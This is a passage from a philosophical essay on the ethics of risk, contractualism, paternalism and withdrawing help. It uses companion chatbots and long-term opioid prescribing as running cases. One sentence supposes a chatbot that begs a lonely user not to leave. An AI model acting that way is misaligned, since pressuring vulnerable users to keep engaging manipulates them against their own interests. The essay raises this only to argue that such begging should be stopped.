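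*Competing Claims and Separate Persons* (2012), a philosopher's blog post, offers a utilitarian reply, arguing that a theory can value each person separately, and give us reason to regret each person's loss, without changing which acts are right. Critics can answer that regret does little for the person who bears the loss. But a strict ban on trading one person's loss for another's gain would forbid too much. Porter (2012), in *In Defence of the Priority View*, cites David Brink's point that if only a person's own gains could make up for their losses, no policy could leave anyone worse off overall. Even the child-proof cap would be wrong, because it slows adults by a few seconds to protect other people's children.

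Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, point out that when a gamble goes badly, the gain a person might have had doesn't compensate them, because it never happened. Whoever chose the gamble for them can still say it was worth taking for their sake, since both possible futures were theirs, but couldn't say this if the person had faced the risk purely for someone else's benefit.

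Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, used this difference to argue against prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who gets it. In their example, a person has an even chance of developing a slight impairment, which limits how far she can walk, or a very severe one, which leaves her unable to sit up for much of the day. Before she knows which she will develop, she must take either a treatment that would cure the slight impairment or one that would make the very severe impairment a little less severe. If she is indifferent between the treatments, a stranger who chooses for her may be indifferent too. But if the stranger is choosing for a group in which half will develop each impairment, the stranger should treat the very severe one, because curing the slight one would help only the people who are better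 off. Prioritarians favor treating the very severe impairment in both cases, so Otsuka and Voorhoeve accuse them of ignoring the difference between one person's gamble and a trade between people.

Porter replies that it isn't obviously wrong to protect a single person from the worst outcome, even if doing so somewhat lowers her expected well-being. Knowing that both outcomes would be hers isn't enough to decide what to do. If a killer deserves ten years in prison, a judge who believes people should get the punishment they deserve would not offer her an even chance of fifteen years or freedom.

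In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Parfit (2012) imagines that Tom is equally likely to be very badly off, at 10 on a scale of well-being, or very well off, at 80. A stranger can either raise him by 10 if he is badly off or by 11 if he is well off. Parfit then adds Ted, who would get the same benefits but is badly off if Tom is well off, and vice versa. On Otsuka and Voorhoeve's argument, the stranger may gamble on the larger benefit when there is only Tom, but should help whoever is badly off when there are two people. Parfit doubts that Tom's complaint about a lost gamble could be justified only when Ted is there, since Tom's prospects are the same in both cases. Otsuka's *Prioritarianism and the Separateness of Persons* (2012) replies that there are competing claims only when there are two people, and that prioritarians overlook these claims.

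The disagreement matters most when someone has to choose for one other person, such as a parent deciding whether a lonely ten-year-old may have a chatbot. A prioritarian parent would give up some expected benefit to guard against the worst outcome. Otsuka and Voorhoeve would let the parent choose whatever seems best for the child on balance, at least if the parent ignores how well off other children are.

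### When everyone can expect to gain

The people a product will help and the people it will harm often look alike beforehand. Suppose 100 lonely users would each score 50 on a well-being scale without a certain chatbot. With it, 95 of them rise to 60 and five fall to 10, and nobody can tell in advance which five. Each user has a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 40. Open access therefore gives every user an expected gain of 7.5, although five of them will certainly lose a great deal.

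Philosophers who accept Rawls's objection often turn to contractualism, which T. M. Scanlon developed. On this view, an act is right only if it can be justified to each person it affects. Contractualists compare people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up, so preventing any number of headaches can't justify letting someone die. They disagree about whether to judge complaints by people's prospects beforehand (ex ante) or by how things turn out (ex post).

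*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) defends the ex ante version. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) sets out Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but paralyzes one of each child's legs. A riskier vaccine gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralyzed leg 8 and death 0, the riskier vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for each child. Frick would choose it, although about 1,000 children will die, because anyone who cared only about one particular child would choose it for that child. Frick would reject a vaccine certain to fail 1,000 children whose names we knew, since nobody could justify it to them by appealing to their own prospects.

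Frick's reasoning favors open access to the hypothetical chatbot. A ban would lower every user's expected well-being by 7.5, so the regulator could not tell any of them that the ban was for their own good.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue against deciding for people by their prospects alone. Two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger called Teresa gives them a medicine. One medicine would leave both with considerably impaired sight (worth 0.8 to each). The other would leave one child, picked by chance, with perfect sight (1) and the other with a severe impairment (0.65). The second medicine has a higher expected value for each child, at 0.825. But Teresa cares about the worse-off child, and if she knew which child would be unlucky, she would choose the first medicine, whether it was Adam or Bill. Since she would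 make the same choice whatever she learned, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should make it now. Their argument doesn't apply if only Adam needs treatment, because full information would then sometimes favor the gamble.

For the 100 chatbot users, their principle favors whichever policy we would choose if we knew who the five were. That choice depends on how much extra weight the worst off deserve. The five lose 200 points in total and the other 95 gain 950, so a ban is better only if each point lost counts more than 4.75 times as much as each point gained. A contractualist who compares individual complaints after the event would favor a ban more readily, because each of the five loses 40 points and nobody else gains more than 10.

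Judging by outcomes could make contractualism very restrictive. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) warns that the risks most public policy creates become hard to justify. For example, delivery vans will eventually kill someone, and no customer's convenience compares with a death. Scanlon first judged by outcomes but later changed his position and credited Frick's work.

### How better prediction changes the answer

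Frick's approach gives different answers as people learn more. The table shows what it implies for the invented chatbot if the only options are open access and a ban. Each user's complaint about a policy is the amount they expect to lose under it compared with the other policy.

| What people know beforehand | Expected change with the chatbot | Largest complaint | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about who the five are | +7.5 for all 100 | 7.5, about a ban | Open access |
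| The five are among 20 particular users | −2.5 for each of the 20, +10 for each of the other 80 | 10, about a ban | Open access |
| Exactly who the five are | −40 for each of the five, +10 for each of the other 95 | 40, about open access | Ban |

The chatbot helps and harms the same people in all three rows. Rüger thinks it is a mistake to let the answer depend on what we know about them. In Rüger's example, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose whether he fires at the one weak box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, leaving those hostages slightly disfigured, with a well-being of 9.5 out of 10. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists agree that you should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected well-being is 9.62 if the villain fires at the weak box and 9.52 if he fires at the others. Frick's view then implies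 that you should let someone die to spare 25 people a minor injury, which is the kind of trade contractualists aim to rule out.

Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, proposes a view between Frick's and Rüger's. Suppose a cloud of dust over California will kill one person, who has a rare genetic predisposition that nobody has identified. Steuwer thinks this person has a full complaint about certain death, because their fate is already settled. If a roulette wheel picks the victim instead, each Californian has only a small chance of dying and so only a small complaint. Researchers rarely know whether a hidden trait already determines which five users the chatbot will harm. If it does, then on this view those five have the same complaint in every row of the table. If the harm depends on luck, such as whether a friend happens to call on a bad night, each user has only a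 5% risk to complain about.

These views conflict less if a company can restrict only some users. It could restrict the 20 users in the second row, or the five in the third, and give everyone else the chatbot. In the second row, 15 of the 20 would miss a gain of 10, but each of the 20 could still expect to do better without the chatbot.

A company might therefore prefer not to find out whom its product harms, so it can keep saying every user can expect to gain. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reject this excuse. If Teresa could easily learn which child would lose, she should find out, and she couldn't justify her choice to Bill by citing ignorance she could have avoided. Frick also expects people to look for such information, but only if the burden of doing so is reasonable. A large chatbot company could easily compare outcomes among groups of consenting users. Asking every user about their friendships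 and past illnesses would be a much greater burden, mainly because it would intrude on their privacy.

Frick's view also gives known people an advantage over unknown ones. In another example, we can either rescue Jones, a trapped miner, or spend the money on safety measures that would cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners. Frick would rescue Jones, because nobody else has as much at stake beforehand, even though we should expect two more of the others to die. Similarly, Frick's view supports the woman with back pain against a dose limit meant to stop pills reaching other people, because she faces a definite loss while each stranger gets a tiny reduction in risk.

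With 1,000 other miners, however, rescuing Jones would mean about 20 expected deaths. Frick admits that his theory goes too far in this case and that the total loss of life should also count. Rüger objects that a theory has little value if it must be supplemented whenever it gives an unwelcome answer. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, agrees that Frick's kind of view can't be a complete ethics of risk but thinks it captures something important. A regulator who counted only deaths would ignore how heavily a dose limit burdens a single patient.

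### Why priority for the worst off doesn't settle it

Putting the worst off first avoids these disputes in the case of the child-proof cap, but not here, because the worst-off people both gain the most and are harmed the most.

The invented ban discussed earlier spares each of 50 high-need users a harm of 10 but takes away help worth *G* from each, and it leaves 950 other users worse off by 0.2 each. If effects on high-need users count three times as much as effects on others, the total when *G* is 8 changes from −90 to +110, so the ban now does more good than harm. When *G* is 12, the total changes from −290 to −490, so the ban looks even worse. Priority for the worst off multiplies the ban's effect on high-need users but doesn't determine whether that effect is good or bad. It also makes errors in measuring the effect more serious.

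Priority also doesn't help much in choosing among high-need users. In the invented trial, 45% of them did badly with access, compared with 50% without it. Someone whom access harms ends up as badly off as someone who would have done well with access but never got it. Even someone who decides as Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve recommend would choose open access over a ban, because fewer people end up badly off.

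The answer could change if the harms are worse than the losses from a ban. An overdose death is worse than a year of moderate pain, so a prioritarian would give it much more weight. But forced tapering and sudden shutdowns may also lead to suicides, so a ban could cause deaths too.

Many people also think it is worse to cause harm than to fail to help. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve leave this question aside because nobody in their cases imposes a harm. If causing harm is worse, a user whom a chatbot pushes toward suicide has a stronger complaint against the company than a lonely person who never got the chatbot. This supports caution about releasing a product more than it supports taking one away from people who already rely on it.

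### When someone else may decide

People also differ in how much risk they are willing to take. Scharding (2020) objects that Frick's approach ignores this, since a cautious person could reasonably reject a gamble that others would accept. Scharding proposes using the population's average attitude to risk, but that would still force some people to take more risk than they want and allow others less. Where a product mainly affects its user, an alternative is to let each person choose how much risk to take.

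The philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Self* (1986), asked when the law may interfere with a person's choice to risk harm to themselves. Soft paternalism allows interference only when the choice isn't really voluntary, or for long enough to find out whether it is. In John Stuart Mill's example, a man is about to step onto a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe. We may hold him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. Hard paternalism would let us stop him even if he knew the danger and chose to cross anyway. Feinberg accepted soft paternalism and rejected hard paternalism.

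A soft paternalist could approve of a waiting period before a large dose increase, or of a chatbot that stops to ask a distressed user whether they understand what they are about to do. Permanently cutting off the 30-year-old man would be hard paternalism if he knows that he may be losing friends because of the chatbot and still wants to talk to it. Feinberg also thought that the more serious and less reversible a choice's risks are, the more clearly voluntary the choice should be. By that standard, we should ask more questions of someone who wants to double an opioid dose than of someone who wants another hour of conversation.

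This sliding scale is open to abuse, because an official who dislikes a choice can always decide that it wasn't voluntary enough. One safeguard is to examine how a person decides rather than what they decide. American doctors often look for four abilities, which Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso described in 1988: understanding the relevant facts, appreciating that they apply to oneself, reasoning about the options, and stating a choice.

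Distress can weaken these abilities for a time. Many suicidal crises pass, so delaying a person in crisis may protect what that person will want next week. Long-lasting unhappiness is different. The woman with back pain has been depressed for most of nine years. If depression alone took away a patient's right to choose, many of those with the most to gain from pain treatment would have no say in it.

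Dependence makes it harder to tell whether a restriction respects a user's wishes. In 1971 Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict, who craves a drug but wishes he didn't. Restricting the drug might give him what he wants on reflection. A willing addict doesn't wish to be free of the craving, so the same restriction would override his considered choice. One way to respect both is to let people set their own limits in advance, such as a cap on nightly chatbot use that takes a week to change.

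Some philosophers doubt that people with a severe addiction can consent. In 2002 Louis Charland argued that we should not presume that people addicted to heroin are competent to consent to trials that offer them heroin. Critics replied that addicted people can weigh their options when they are not in withdrawal, and often change their behavior when incentives change. The critics' view seems better supported. Charland's view would also have kept people out of trials like the Dutch ones, where many people improved after other treatments had failed.

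A product can also shape the choice to keep using it. If a chatbot begs a lonely user not to leave and the user stays, that is weak evidence that they want to. But this is a reason to stop the chatbot from begging, not to ban the user.

Legal rules for young people sometimes depend on individual ability instead of age. In the *Gillick* case of 1985, Britain's highest court held that a child under 16 can consent to medical treatment if she understands it well enough. A doctor can judge this in conversation, but a chatbot company with millions of young users can't interview them all. An age limit is a crude substitute that will be unfair to some mature 15-year-olds. Parents have some knowledge of the child, but letting them decide fails a teenager who turned to the chatbot because of trouble at home.

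The role of the person deciding also matters. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that Teresa need not follow even adults' wishes, because the medicine is hers to give and the adults have incomplete information. They accept that someone acting as another person's agent may have good reason to follow that person's wishes. A doctor treating the woman with back pain is close to being her agent and should do what is best for her. A public health agency also has a duty to be fair to everyone, so it can reasonably give weight to people who will end up worst off. When an agency tells doctors what dose to prescribe, it risks making them act for the agency instead of their patients.

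Camerer and colleagues hoped that asymmetric paternalism could win over opponents of regulation as well as its supporters, because it should do little or no harm to people who choose well. But high-need users who have chosen well may lose the most from a ban on opioids or companion chatbots. If a ban helps each mistaken user as much as it harms each user who chose well, it does high-need users more good than harm only when most of them are mistaken, and nobody has shown that they are.

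A setting that people can change comes closer to what Camerer and colleagues had in mind. A reminder to take a break is easy to dismiss. But the most dependent users may also be the quickest to dismiss it, so it could miss the people who need it most. Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, says that people who reject such a nudge may have good reasons, since they may know best how to live their own lives. He notes that others, including Sarah Conly, defend coercive paternalism more openly, and adds that very strong evidence might justify mandates and bans. The evidence on companion chatbots is not nearly that strong.

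### Judging people by predictions

If a policy restricts only the people a test predicts the product will harm, it spares everyone else, but it treats those it restricts according to what happened to people like them. A patient who has never misused a tablet might lose her prescription because of her family history. She can object that her doctor should judge her as an individual, not as a member of a statistical group. Frederick Schauer, in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), answers that nearly all judgments about people rely on generalizations. Even a doctor who interviews her at length draws on experience of other patients. Few people find age limits insulting, though they rely on a cruder generalization than most tests do.

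Schauer shows that we can't avoid generalizing, but some generalizations are worse than others. A score based on the patient's own recent behavior gives her some control over how others treat her, while one that counts childhood abuse against her further disadvantages someone who was already wronged. Counting the abuse would be easier to defend if it led to an offer of counselling or naloxone, because she would then get extra help instead of losing her treatment.

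A label itself can also do harm. A patient whose record marks her as a likely drug seeker may get worse pain relief for a broken leg years later. Even a helpful response would carry some of this stigma if other people could see it. Doctors and companies can limit the harm by letting labels expire, telling people what the labels are based on, and giving them a way to correct mistakes.

Fairness between groups is difficult even when a test works equally well in all of them. Suppose a test catches 80% of the people in danger and wrongly flags 10% of the others, in two groups of 1,000. In the first group, 200 people are in danger. The test flags 160 of them and 80 others, so two-thirds of its flags are right. In the second group, 50 people are in danger. The test flags 40 of them and 95 others, so 30% of its flags are right. A flagged person in the second group is therefore much more likely to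 lose the product needlessly. A stricter cut-off for that group would make its flags more reliable but would miss more of its members in danger. When danger is more common in one group, no imperfect test can have the same rates of both kinds of error and equally reliable flags in both groups.

A ban at least treats everyone the same, and some would prefer it for that reason. Parfit discusses a well-known objection to valuing equality for its own sake. If some people are partly blind, making everyone blind would create equality but would not be better in any way. The objection applies here because someone whom a test would wrongly restrict also loses the product under a ban, and gains nothing when others lose it too. A ban does spare that person the stigma of being singled out. How much this matters depends on how visible the restriction is and how often the test is wrong.

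### Withholding and withdrawing

Medical guidelines on life support often state that stopping a treatment is morally no different from not starting it, if all else is equal. One practical reason is that if stopping were considered worse, doctors might hesitate to try a treatment that could help, for fear of being unable to end it. But with long-term opioids all else isn't equal, because the treatment has changed the patient's body and she has planned her life around it.

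When a company closes a chatbot that it encouraged users to rely on, it owes them more than a stranger would, including fair warning, a gradual change and help in finding an alternative. The company might say that it is only ending its own help. In a 1993 article on withdrawing aid, Jeff McMahan considers a boy who has plugged a hole in a dike with his finger and then walks away. McMahan thinks that the boy lets the flood happen and doesn't cause it, because the town was relying on help that he was still providing. But the boy didn't make the hole, while the company helped to create the need that it now leaves unmet. A doctor who raised a patient's dose over several years also helped to create the patient's need, and so has the same duties.

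When the woman's doctor retires, her new doctor will have done nothing to create her dependence, but it would be strange if she lost her claim to careful treatment for that reason. The health system as a whole encouraged such prescribing, so it is fair to expect the system to ensure that some doctor takes her on.

Giving existing users special protection may look unfair to newcomers. Of two people with the same pain, one may get the drug only because she started before the rules changed. The risks of stopping justify continuing her treatment while those risks last, but they don't give her a permanent right to the drug.

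Such protection could also encourage a company that expects a ban to sign up as many dependent users as possible so that regulators hesitate to act. But a duty to users need not protect the company's profits. A regulator could forbid new accounts at once and make the company keep the service running for existing users, without advertising or new charges, while they find other support.

### Giving affected people a part in the decision

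High-need users have a strong claim to help make the rules that affect them. They know things that officials and researchers can easily miss, such as what a patient does on the day a pharmacy turns her away. Records of overdoses and deaths also leave out much of what these users would lose under a ban. Even if their evidence changed nothing, a rule is easier to accept when its makers have listened to the people it affects.

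Users who take part in policy hearings may not represent the rest. People who feel that a chatbot saved their lives have a strong reason to attend, while those it harmed may be ashamed, too ill to attend, or dead. Bereaved parents can speak for some of them, but may describe a child's needs differently than the child would have. People who have never used the product but might later benefit from it are even less likely to attend.

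Companies can also distort the discussion. A 2018 report by US Senate staff found that five opioid makers paid nearly $9 million to 14 groups working on pain and related issues between 2012 and 2017. Some members of such groups surely believed what they said, and patients in pain needed someone to speak for them. But regulators should know who pays a group before they treat its views as those of patients. They could also recruit both current and former users of the product and pay them directly for their time.

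Taking part in a decision is also different from consenting to it. If 95 of the 100 lonely users voted for open access, that would not oblige the other five to take the risk. If most voted for a ban, they would be deciding for those who wanted the chatbot. A panel of users is better suited to advising on matters that one person can't settle alone, such as how much warning a company must give before it changes a companion chatbot, or what a doctor may do with a risk score.
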